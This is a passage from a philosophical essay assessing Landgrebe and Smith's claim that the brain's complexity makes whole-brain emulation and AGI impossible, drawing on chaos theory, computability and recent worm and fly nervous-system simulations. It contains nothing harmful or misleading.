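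Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an archaeum, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium. They say that more than 100,000 biomolecules interact in it and change their properties as they keep it alive. We can predict some of what it does, but we cannot model how it functions as a whole. If we can't do this for an archaeum, they argue, we have little hope of doing it for a brain with some 86 billion neurons.

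Biologists have made some progress in modelling whole cells. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a computer model that simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, from birth to division. The model correctly predicted about four times in five whether the bacterium could live without a given gene. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that this is a partial success with one of the simplest organisms known. But the bacterium feeds itself and reproduces, so animate drivenness did not prevent the researchers from modelling it to that extent.

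### What happens as the system runs?

Ergodicity is a relation between what one system does over a long time and what states are possible for it. Landgrebe and Smith call a system ergodic if, over a sufficiently long period, the time it spends in any region of its phase space is proportional to the size of that region. For a region A of a phase space S, this means that

(time spent in A) / (total time) → (volume of A) / (volume of S)

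as the total time grows. They say that the pistons of a steam engine behave like this. Strictly, they do not, because a piston in a steadily running engine repeats one cycle of positions and speeds and never visits most of the other combinations. The point they need still holds for the engine, since anyone who watches it for an hour will have a good idea of what it does at that speed in general.

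A non-ergodic system provides no such assurance. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of children in a playground, where patterns emerge and then change for any of countless reasons. A brain is similar, because what a woman does this year depends on what she happened to learn years ago. However long we observed her, we would not learn how she would have behaved if she had had a different childhood.

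Somebody who knows the rule behind a non-ergodic process can still model it. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and a player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles down, but it might settle near 20 per cent in one game and near 70 per cent in the next. Over many games the average is 50 per cent. The process is non-ergodic, so one game, however long, does not show what such games do in general. Even so, a few lines of code can simulate the urn perfectly, including its growing number of balls.

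Somebody who has only a list of the colours drawn in one game could not recover the real rule from it, however skilled they were at statistics, because the list looks exactly like a series of tosses of a biased coin.

The remaining property is chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting conditions grow roughly exponentially, so that

error at time t ≈ (starting error) × e^(λt)

where λ measures how quickly neighbouring states separate. Better measurement helps surprisingly little. Cutting the starting error to a tenth lengthens a useful forecast by about 2.3/λ, and cutting it to a hundredth lengthens it by only twice as much. This is why nobody can say whether it will rain on a given street at three o'clock a month from now. A steam engine in its main function isn't like this. If the boiler pressure is slightly higher than the driver thought, the train goes slightly faster, and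 the spinning governor that James Watt fitted to his engines corrects even that.

Simon mentions computer models and brain recordings suggesting that activity in the cortex may be chaotic, or weakly so, in some circumstances. He adds that we can't know this without investigation, since non-chaotic models of decision-making also exist. If brains are chaotic, no model could predict a particular person's exact behavior for long. That matters to emulation only if an emulation has to make such predictions.

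### Equations and training data

Landgrebe and Smith recognise two basic ways to obtain a mathematical model. A scientist can write the equations, or a machine-learning program can find a suitable function by adjusting parameters to fit data. They think both methods, and combinations of them, fail for complex systems.

Explicit equations need a fixed list of variables and known laws, and the properties of complex systems put both in doubt. Landgrebe and Smith point out that *Principles of Neural Science*, a standard 1,696-page textbook, contains almost no mathematics. They also mention that researchers cannot write an exact model of honeybee conditioning that holds across laboratories, even those with the same set-up.

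These are fair signs of how little neuroscientists understand at the level of behaviour. But Sandberg and Bostrom plan to write equations for small parts such as patches of membrane, not for behaviour, and mathematics has worked better at that scale. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations that reproduce the form and speed of an impulse in a squid's nerve fibre.

Machine learning does not require the scientist to know the laws. It requires examples, and it works best when new cases resemble the training data. According to Landgrebe and Smith, data from a non-ergodic process are never representative of the process, because there is no stable distribution from which to draw them. A program trained on recorded conversations will sooner or later be used in one that differs from them in a way that matters, and it will fail as no human speaker would. The same goes for a self-driving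 car when a flock of low-flying birds appears just as a child runs into the road. The program's ability to learn does not help, since in their view a trained network in use is a deterministic function like any other.

The urn example supports part of this argument. A program that saw only the colours drawn in one game would learn the wrong pattern. But with records from thousands of games, it could learn how the games vary, and developers similarly train language models on the writings of millions of people. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith cited chatbots' continuing failure to book a room or a flight smoothly as evidence, but that evidence is now out of date. By 2024 Simon was remarking on how sensitive to context language models had become in only a few years. Their success shows that a model can achieve a great deal even if its training data are not perfectly representative.

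The argument from training data applies mainly to programs that learn from a record of behaviour. The builders of a whole-brain emulation would instead measure the brain's parts and apply the rules those parts follow. If they used machine learning to estimate some of the rules, they would need recordings that covered the relevant conditions. But a recording of how one type of synapse responds to a thousand different stimuli is much easier to obtain than a representative sample of human life.

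### The argument from computability

The case against each kind of model takes up much of the book. Landgrebe and Smith also have a shorter argument, on page 116, that would make the survey unnecessary. In outline, it is:

1. A computer can run a model only if the model is equivalent to an algorithm built from certain basic functions, which the logician Alonzo Church identified in the 1930s.
2. Any combination of those functions "is always a model of a logic system", even if someone uses it to approximate a complex one.
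3. When the model runs, it becomes a process in the computer, which is itself a logic system.
4. That process is not part of the complex system it approximates.
5. So no computable model is a synoptic and adequate model of a complex system.

Simon thinks this confuses two meanings of "model". In one sense, an object can be a model of itself, or of something just like it, as a car in a showroom is. He calls such models "Lagadonian", a name he connects with the philosopher David Lewis and which recalls the academy of Lagado in *Gulliver's Travels*, where sages held up objects instead of using words. A running program is a model of a logic system in this sense, because it is a process in a logic system. In the other sense, a model represents something and can be different in nature from what it represents. A map is flat, but it can still show where the mountains are. So a program can be an orderly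 process in a computer and also represent a process in a hurricane or a brain. The nature of the computer does not determine whether the program represents that process well enough.

Simon also replies that the argument would prove too much. In the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, each square on a grid is either on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. The rule is short, but in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. The game is complex by any ordinary standard, yet it is a computation that a computer runs exactly.

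Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a model is adequate only if it makes predictions without running a complete simulation. Simon grants that, on this definition, there may be no adequate models of complex systems. But a computation can then also be a complex system, so the brain's being a complex system would no longer show that it isn't a computer.

He therefore sets the short argument aside and turns to the survey of methods, which he finds much stronger. Many of the relevant equations have no exact solution, and chaos, changing variables and non-ergodicity make approximation harder. He thinks these are limits in principle and that adequate models will be out of reach in at least some cases. For the sake of argument, he grants that nobody can adequately model some complex systems.

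B2 is the stronger claim that nobody can build a good enough model of any complex system. The master argument works only if this is true of the human brain when the model's purpose is to match human intelligence. "Complex" must also have the same demanding sense in B3 as in B2. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather?* reports that brain researchers increasingly believe that complex systems support functions such as memory and navigation. They mean systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone because it depends on how the parts interact. A system can fit that description without having all seven of Landgrebe and Smith's properties, so agreement among neuroscientists that the brain is complex doesn't establish B3 as Landgrebe and Smith intend it.

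### Three senses of "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three things that people may mean when they call something impossible.

Something is technically impossible if we cannot do it with the technology we have. Landgrebe and Smith's example was controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it uses. In December 2022, a few months after their book appeared, scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy from a fusion reaction than their lasers delivered to the target, though far less than the lasers drew from the grid.

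Something is physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics. As an example, Landgrebe and Smith cite the physicist Edward Purcell's "scallop theorem", but they state it too broadly, as if nothing could swim in a very viscous fluid. The theorem rules out only swimming by a motion that looks the same forwards and backwards, like a scallop's shell opening and closing. Bacteria swim in such fluids by rotating a corkscrew-shaped tail.

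Landgrebe and Smith say that synoptic and adequate models of complex systems are mathematically impossible. Something is impossible in this sense if a mathematically specified problem has no solution, whatever data, hardware or talent we bring to it. Fjelland accepts the claim in this strong form.

Their two examples of mathematical impossibility are a general formula for the motion of several bodies that attract one another, and an algorithm for Turing's halting problem. The first example shows that a model can be adequate without an exact solution. NASA has no such formula, but it steered its DART spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres across and seven million miles away, and changed the asteroid's course. Its engineers calculated the motions step by step, as an emulation would calculate the states of a brain. Simon also uses this example, but warns that approximation may not work as well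 for systems whose parts keep changing.

To show that a good enough model of the brain is mathematically impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would need to prove that no computable model can meet the stated requirements. The argument on page 116 has the right form for such a proof, but it fails if Simon is right. A survey of existing methods, however thorough, cannot replace a proof, because mathematicians might later find new methods. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about dynamical systems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers them in every case. Simon observes that nobody has shown that a modeller of the brain would have to answer these questions.

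Landgrebe and Smith were more guarded in the 2021 paper. They said that nobody could engineer an intelligent agent with today's mathematics, and that new methods might come only if mathematics and physics were fundamentally transformed. In the book they say that the necessary discoveries would have to go further than the invention of calculus, that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg considered such an advance impossible, and that nobody has proposed one since. They say that two papers on turbulence by Andrey Kolmogorov raised hopes in 1941, but that researchers later gave up those hopes.

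The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument. It adds a chapter on the status and limits of physics, which Landgrebe and Smith present as a grounding for the rest of the book. This chapter comes before the one on complex systems, so the chapter that answers Chalmers is now Chapter 10 instead of Chapter 9.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They think hoping for new mathematics that could model a mind is as idle as hoping for new physics that would permit perpetual motion. But physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics, which apply to every possible design, not just those inventors have tried. Landgrebe and Smith have not identified a comparable law that covers every possible model of a brain.

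## Must an emulation predict the brain it copies?

Premise B1 of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that emulating a system's behaviour in software requires a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour. But they define emulation as the imitation of one thing's behaviour by another, which requires less. An impressionist, for example, can imitate a politician without knowing how the politician will vote. B1 is reasonable if "predict" means working out what such a system might do in given circumstances, but far more demanding if it means forecasting what one particular brain will do.

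Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it reproduces the brain's internal causes. They treat how well its predictions match the real brain as a separate question, which they call faithfulness. They still want predictions, because builders can find mistakes by comparing a model's activity with recordings they didn't use to build it. But a model could pass that test over a few seconds and still be useless for predicting what the brain it copies will do next week.

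### A chaotic rule

Of Landgrebe and Smith's seven properties of complex systems, chaos is the most obvious obstacle to forecasting. A very simple rule shows how much harm it does. Take a number x between 0 and 1, apply

x → 4x(1 − x)

and then apply the rule again to the result, over and over. Starting from 0.3, the values are 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225, 0.0879 and so on, with no obvious pattern.

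If we write x as sin²(πθ), the rule doubles θ at each step, along with any error in θ. The error in x therefore roughly doubles too. If we know the starting value to within 10⁻¹⁰, the error after n steps is about 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, by step 33 the error is nearly as wide as the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately would gain only three more steps.

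The long-run distribution of the values is another matter. The share of them that fall below any number a settles at

(2/π) arcsin √a

for almost every starting value. About 20 per cent fall below 0.1 and another 20 per cent above 0.9, but only 6 per cent fall between 0.45 and 0.55. A computer that stores 16 digits loses the true sequence after about fifty steps. If we let it run for 100,000 steps, its values still fall in these proportions.

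*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2023) quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, takes this as a claim about how much computing a complete model would need. It reads more naturally as a claim about errors, and on that reading the map is a counterexample. The computed values deviate exponentially from the true ones until the error is as large as it can get, but they still behave like values of the map.

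Chaos alone therefore does not prevent emulation. An emulated woman might order fish on an evening when the real woman hesitated and then ordered lamb. This difference would not show that the emulation had failed, just as a different run of values does not show that the computer has the wrong map.

The map is easier to predict than a brain, however, because we know its rule exactly and the rule never changes. An error in x makes the predicted sequence wrong, but an error in the rule can also make the predicted kind of behaviour wrong. If the 4 becomes 3.2, the values soon settle into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, which a modeller still using 4 would not predict. Landgrebe and Smith think brains change in this way all the time, as they gain new elements and old elements take on new roles.

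Nearly every starting value of the map also leads to the same long-run proportions, but a brain may not settle into any such proportions. If a man's character depends on what happened to him one afternoon when he was nine, a small error at the start could turn his emulation into a different sort of person. If the emulation follows the right rule, it would still be a sort of person he might have become. Whether that is good enough depends on what the emulation is for.

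### Copying one brain or making another

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon uses hurricanes to distinguish predicting a particular system from simulating one of its kind. Nobody can predict more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a modeller can simulate a hurricane that does the kinds of things hurricanes do. Philosophers call the individual storm a token and its kind a type.

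Simon applies the distinction to his own version of the emulation argument, which concludes that our brains are not computers. In outline:

1. Our brains are too complex to model adequately.
2. If we cannot model them adequately, we cannot emulate them faithfully enough for whole-brain emulation.
3. If we cannot emulate them that faithfully, they are not computers.

He grants the first premise for the sake of argument and asks what "faithfully enough" means. If an emulation of Simon has to make every choice Simon would, the second premise is true, since no model could guarantee that. But the third premise is then false, because a program might have human-level intelligence for the same general reasons Simon does without mimicking him perfectly. If the emulation only has to be a representative example of human-level intelligence, the second premise is false instead, because modellers might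 produce one without being able to predict anyone's choices.

The argument in Landgrebe and Smith's foreword has the same ambiguity. If emulation means matching one brain choice by choice, B1 is true. But A2, the premise that engineers can achieve AGI only by emulating the human neurocognitive system, is then false, because a machine can be as intelligent as a person without being a copy of any person. If emulation means making another system of the same kind, A2 is easier to accept, but B1 no longer requires a forecast of any actual brain.

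Landgrebe and Smith do sometimes seem to have individuals in mind. Rapaport quotes them as saying that we would have to understand the relation between mind and body for individual human beings rather than for general types. He answers that there is no generic brain to copy, only a range of human ability, and that an AGI has to fall somewhere within that range.

Artificial systems, like living things, can be impossible to copy exactly. Simon points out that nobody can replicate the behaviour of an artificial neural network without knowing its exact parameters. One slightly stronger connection could change a few important decisions, and the effects would multiply from there. This is no reason to think the network doesn't compute.

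Simon expects some readers to reply that a simulated brain might differ from all human brains, not just from the one it copied. He answers with the example of the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that Pete Rock and the Wu-Tang Clan used. It places beats on a coarse grid, so it cannot capture the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. A sceptic might say that nobody can make music with an SP-1200, because making music would mean replicating a human drummer perfectly. We would reply that the records are still music, and that the sceptic has to explain why the difference in timing makes them something else. Simon thinks that "human-level intelligence" is a broad category like music, and that "strictly human intelligence" is only one part of it.

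The analogy is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact copy, but it isn't evidence that an emulation would work, because we have heard the SP-1200 and nobody has observed an emulated person. Simon accepts this and says it remains open whether a computer can have the general features that make people intelligent.

A person who hopes to live on as an emulation has an aim somewhere between the two. She doesn't need it to make exactly the choices she would have made, but she wants it to have her memories and temperament, so an emulation of a typical human being would be no use to her. General knowledge of how brains work could not supply her memories and temperament, since they depend on her history. A scan would have to record her own brain accurately enough to preserve what she has learned. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, adds that people can change over time and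 still be the same person, as they do when they grow up.

### No known method and no possible method

Rapaport's main complaint is about the word "cannot" in the claim that we cannot model complex systems. It may mean that mathematicians currently know no method of doing so, or that no such method could exist. He calls these the "Epistemic Cannot" and the "Logical Cannot". Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second, but Rapaport argues that their evidence supports only the first. He cites places where they hedge, such as their statements that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model" and that nobody can model the central nervous system with any existing form of mathematics.

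He contrasts this with Turing's short proof about the halting problem. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs for ever if H outputs that D stops, and stops if H outputs that D runs for ever. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

This proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Landgrebe and Smith have only a survey of methods, and Rapaport doubts that it covers even the existing ones. They say that computers can run only three types of mathematical logic. He names others, including relevance logic, which researchers have used in AI for some 40 years at Buffalo, where he and Smith both work. The omission is minor, but their book's conclusion depends on having considered every option.

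Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case, but programmers can often show that a particular program will stop. Likewise, even a proof that no method works for every complex system would leave open whether some method works for the brain.

Landgrebe and Smith may still be right to be pessimistic. Rapaport's objection shows only that they have not established that emulation is impossible. Chalmers's premise is that we will be able to emulate the brain within centuries, and the mere possibility of new mathematics is little reason to believe that.

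### Models that leave things out

Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith ask too much of a model. He relies on *Limits of Correctness in Computers*, a 1985 paper by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, which argues that every model is partial because it represents some details and leaves out others. Thinking has to be partial as well, because anyone who tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

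People act on incomplete models all the time. A hot-air balloonist needs to know how heating the air affects the balloon, but a list of every air molecule's position would only distract her. Drivers don't have a complete model of the traffic either. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers have never had that reliability. He would judge the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents overall than human drivers, even if people would have avoided some of the kinds of accidents the cars have.

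But this argument involves two different models: the model of its surroundings that an intelligent system uses to decide what to do, and the model of the brain that engineers use to build the system. People get by with a rough model of the world, which shows that an AGI could too, but not that engineers could build one from a rough model of the brain. A rough model could leave out a part the brain needs to work, just as a copy of a watch that lacks one small gear doesn't tell the time.

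An emulation can leave out details that don't affect intelligence, but nobody yet knows which details do. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons and the diffusion of signalling molecules. They think only experiments can show which of these matter. Rapaport is right that a model does not have to be complete, but builders still have to find out how much they can leave out.

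### From synapses down to atoms

Simon's review discusses a weaker claim that Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on, which is that our brains' complexity must have something to do with our success, so even a system of the same type would need the seven properties. Simon doubts this, because we want a system with human-level intelligence, not one as complex as a human. He also thinks that digital systems can have the properties. A neural network's parameters change during training, and it often gets stuck at a solution that is better than its near neighbours but not the best. It therefore never explores most of the alternatives, and Simon counts this as non-ergodic behaviour.

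This is a fair answer to the point about ergodicity, but a weaker one to the point about change. Training normally alters the values of a fixed list of parameters, whereas Landgrebe and Smith say that a brain acquires new variables. Zanichelli and colleagues include such change, in the form of growing and pruning connections, in their minimum standard for a brain emulation.

Whether a new synapse adds a dimension to the brain's phase space depends partly on how a modeller represents the connections between neurons. The modeller could give every pair of neurons a number for the strength of their connection, and set nearly all of these numbers to zero. A new synapse would then change a number from zero without adding a dimension. With 86 billion neurons there would be about 7 × 10²¹ such numbers, so in practice a program would store only the nonzero ones and add others as needed. This program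 would behave identically to one that stored every number, although its phase space would grow and the other's would stay fixed.

Neither program could represent a kind of change that the modeller had not foreseen, so we try a finer description. Molecules are not quite fine enough, because chemical reactions destroy some kinds and create others, so atoms are better. If we treat each atom as a tiny ball, three numbers give its position and three give its momentum, so N atoms have a phase space of 6N dimensions. Growing a synapse is then a movement through that space.

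The number N changes, however, because blood constantly carries oxygen and sugar into the brain and takes carbon dioxide away. The modeller must therefore either simulate the surroundings too or add and remove atoms at the boundary. Neither poses a problem in principle, because an oxygen atom that enters the brain obeys the same laws as those already there. The modeller needs the kinds of thing and the laws they follow to stay fixed, and at this level they do.

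The cost is absurd. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms. Programs that simulate atoms usually advance by about a femtosecond at a time, which means 10¹⁵ steps for each second of thought. Even if each atom needed only a hundred arithmetical operations per step, the total would be

10²⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 10² = 10⁴³ operations per simulated second.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the same order of magnitude for a simulation that follows single molecules. The fastest scientific supercomputers perform a little over 10¹⁸ operations per second, so one would need more than ten million times the age of the universe to simulate one second. This is still an underestimate, because simulating how chemical bonds form and break would require quantum mechanics, which takes much more computing.

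Simulating neurons takes far less computation. For models of the mouse brain that treat each neuron as either a single point or five connected compartments, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, the brain's 86 billion neurons would require about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which existing machines can perform.

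A simulation of atoms also would not provide the forecasts that B1 seems to require. No scanner could record the position of every atom in a brain, and collisions between molecules magnify tiny errors far faster than neurons fire. Such a simulation could at best behave as a brain of that kind might.

In principle, the argument from atoms supports Chalmers's appeal to simulating microphysics, because it removes the objection that the phase space keeps changing. It doesn't help anyone who wants to build an emulation within centuries. Builders will have to model something much coarser, such as patches of membrane or synapses, and at those levels they can again miss a kind of change that matters. Landgrebe and Smith's objection is most serious there, but it then concerns the limits of biologists' knowledge and computing power rather than mathematics.

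### Landgrebe and Smith's reply

The journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on the book in 2024, which included Rapaport's and Simon's papers and a reply by Landgrebe and Smith. In the reply, they deny ever asking for a perfect emulation, and they note that Rapaport uses the word "perfect" or a relative of it 33 times. They claim that we have no idea how to produce an emulation "at any level of exactness", and that we do not even understand how a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met.

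This answers part of Rapaport's objection. Their definition of an adequate model allows for errors that don't matter for the model's purpose, so it is unfair to say that by "adequate" they mean "perfect". But having no idea how to do something is what he calls the Epistemic Cannot, and the parrot is another example of it.

They argue that new methods will not arrive because mathematics can capture only regularities, a limit they attribute to the "almost certainly biological" foundations of our mathematical skills. If so, the impossibility is specific to human mathematicians, unlike the halting problem, which no mathematician of any species could solve. They would also need evidence that the relevant behaviour of brains is irregular in a way nobody could ever describe.

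Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain's blood vessels are full of it, and that the spread of electric currents in the brain resembles it. The first claim is doubtful, because the brain's small vessels are normally too narrow, and the blood in them too slow, for turbulence. Even where the flow is turbulent, a model of thinking might need to include only how much oxygen arrives. The point about electric currents is more relevant, because those currents are part of how neurons work. It would count against emulation if the unpredictable details also affected how intelligently the brain behaves, but Landgrebe and Smith do not argue in their reply that they do.

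In their reply to Simon, Landgrebe and Smith concentrate on other parts of his paper. They disown his separate argument about how people cope with a complex world, and they deny that the Game of Life is a complex system, though they allow that its output can mimic some aspects of one. They say nothing about types and tokens. They come closest to an answer when they return to the parrot example, arguing that to produce even a typical parrot, an engineer would have to know the rules by which parrots work, which they think nobody does. That is a reasonable worry, but it concerns knowledge of the rules, and B1 required predictions of behaviour.

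The reply also makes Landgrebe and Smith's notion of complexity harder to defend. They now say that a system is complex if it has just one of the seven properties, and that a logic system has none of them. The map x → 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, so a machine running it is complex by that test, but the machine is also a computer and therefore, according to them, a logic system. A steam engine would also be complex, because the heat of its fire drives it. If systems this simple are complex, then some complex systems are easy to model well enough for most purposes, and B2 is false. Landgrebe and Smith could save B2 by requiring exact forecasts, but an emulation does not need those.

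In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings agree with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody could deliberately engineer an emulation of the whole brain. They take Landgrebe and Smith to define a machine as something whose outputs its engineers know and intend, and whose behaviour a mathematical model predicts. But they object to this definition because, they say, an intelligent artefact would almost by definition be unpredictable.

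Landgrebe and Smith reply that this definition is not in their book. They say engineers must have some way of testing a machine, but it need not be mathematical. Their example is car tyres, for which there is no mathematical model of how friction slows them down. But the tyres are a counterexample to their claim, earlier in the same reply, that engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Manufacturers know a good deal about rubber, and they test a tyre's grip on a wet road. The builders of an emulation could likewise assemble the parts they understand and compare the result's behaviour with that of a living brain.

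## What have simulations of real nervous systems reproduced?

For decades, researchers have compared simulated nervous systems with living ones, starting with a worm and progressing to pieces of mammalian cortex. Their results are the most direct evidence on Chalmers's premise that we will be able to emulate the brain. But larger models don't necessarily work better. The largest simulations have as many neurons as a human brain but reproduce little more than the signals a brain scanner records, while a much smaller model of a fly has correctly predicted which neurons make the fly eat.

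### Forty years with a worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* normally has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a diagram of how these neurons connect, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a transmitter onto another, and about 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. The work took about fifteen years because the team had to trace each neuron by hand through stacks of printed micrographs.

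The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, few enough for an ordinary laptop to simulate. No model does everything the worm does, though somebody should have emulated it long ago if the wiring were all that mattered.

The diagram itself had faults. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), by Lav Varshney and colleagues, explains that White's team assembled it from several worms and that a major gap remained in the nerve cord along the belly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

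A more serious difficulty is that a wiring diagram shows where neurons connect, but not how strong or fast each connection is. Often it also doesn't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other. Many of the worm's neurons also respond by degrees instead of firing all-or-nothing impulses. Modeling them requires knowing how their ion channels behave, which biologists have measured in only a few cells.

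OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, filled many of these gaps with values from other animals. Its simulated worm can crawl, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches or smells.

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues added the missing feedback in a model called BAAIWorm. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Zhao's team checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against recordings and estimated the rest from neurons with similar functions. They took the wiring from the worm's anatomy, then adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

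BAAIWorm reproduces one behaviour well. Real worms also sleep, search in a definite pattern when food disappears, and learn to approach smells they have encountered alongside food.

### Signals outside the wiring

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts the worm's activity. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in the head and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs had a functional connection, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity.

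They compared these responses with a simulation based on the wiring diagram. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But R², which equals 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

One possible explanation was that the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths. Randi and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections. The simulation then matched the measurements better, but still poorly.

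Part of the remainder came from neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and can affect neurons that have no synapse from the neuron that released them. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, yet many neurons responded when the team stimulated it. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, the responses the team examined most closely shrank or vanished. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides, some of them in less than a second.

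The experiment is limited because the worms were immobilised and came from an engineered strain that crawls much more slowly than ordinary worms. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. But some of the disagreement doesn't depend on the simulation, since many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no functional connection.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a modeller can always miss a variable that matters, and neuropeptides are a good example. Yet Randi and colleagues included their effects by building a simulation from the measured responses instead of the wiring. It predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring-based models did. Other modellers now test their simulations against these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) compares the measured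 responses with the effects of stimulating simulated neurons one at a time, in a network that controls forward and backward crawling.

### A whole fly brain

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 working years correcting its mistakes.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model with remarkably few additions. Every neuron obeys the same two equations:

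dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from its synapses. The constants T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) determine how quickly the voltage and the input fade, respectively. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the other neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. With these values, a single impulse can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses at once, so several impulses usually have to arrive close together.

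The synapse counts came from the connectome. Another program predicted each neuron's transmitter from the micrographs, and the transmitter indicated whether the neuron was excitatory or inhibitory. Shiu's team took the other constants from earlier work and fitted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to eat.

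Because the researchers had tuned the model on the path from sugar to MN9, they could not count activity in MN9 as a success, but they could check which neurons in between carried the signal. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond and that eight of them can activate MN9.

Shiu and colleagues also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 87 per cent, because few types make the proboscis extend. The overall accuracy, 91 per cent of 164 predictions, is inflated for the same reason. The researchers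 acknowledge this and report 84 per cent accuracy for the predictions outside this experiment.

Some of the model's predictions were surprising. It predicted that only one of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate a neuron involved in grooming the antennae, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it, since both connect to it directly, the stronger group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model's results also depended on the real connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation that used them, but in only 1 of 100 when they were shuffled.

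No neuron in the model fires without input, so the model cannot reproduce the effect of neurons that work by silencing a constantly active neighbour. It also failed on a type of neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. Its successes concern which neurons take part in two simple behaviours, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect its firing rates to be accurate.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) relied more heavily on fitting in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their model covers about 45,000 neurons in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the connections from anatomy and used data on gene activity to infer which ones excite and which inhibit. Neither source gave the strength of each kind of synapse or the speed and resting level of each kind of neuron, so the team fitted these values by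 training the network to compute how things were moving in scenes from an animated film.

The modellers did not train the model on recordings from flies, but its neurons still came to behave like real ones. Cells such as T4 and T5 responded to particular directions of motion, as they do in the fly. Combining the connectome with a sensible guess about the circuit's purpose supplied much of the information that the wiring alone leaves out. It is harder to see how modellers could use this method on a whole human brain, since nobody can write down a task that captures what all of it is for.

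Other predictions still need testing. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from wiring alone that six types of cell help the fly to see shapes. If experiments confirm this, researchers will have learned what a circuit does from its anatomy before anyone recorded its activity.

### The fly in a virtual body

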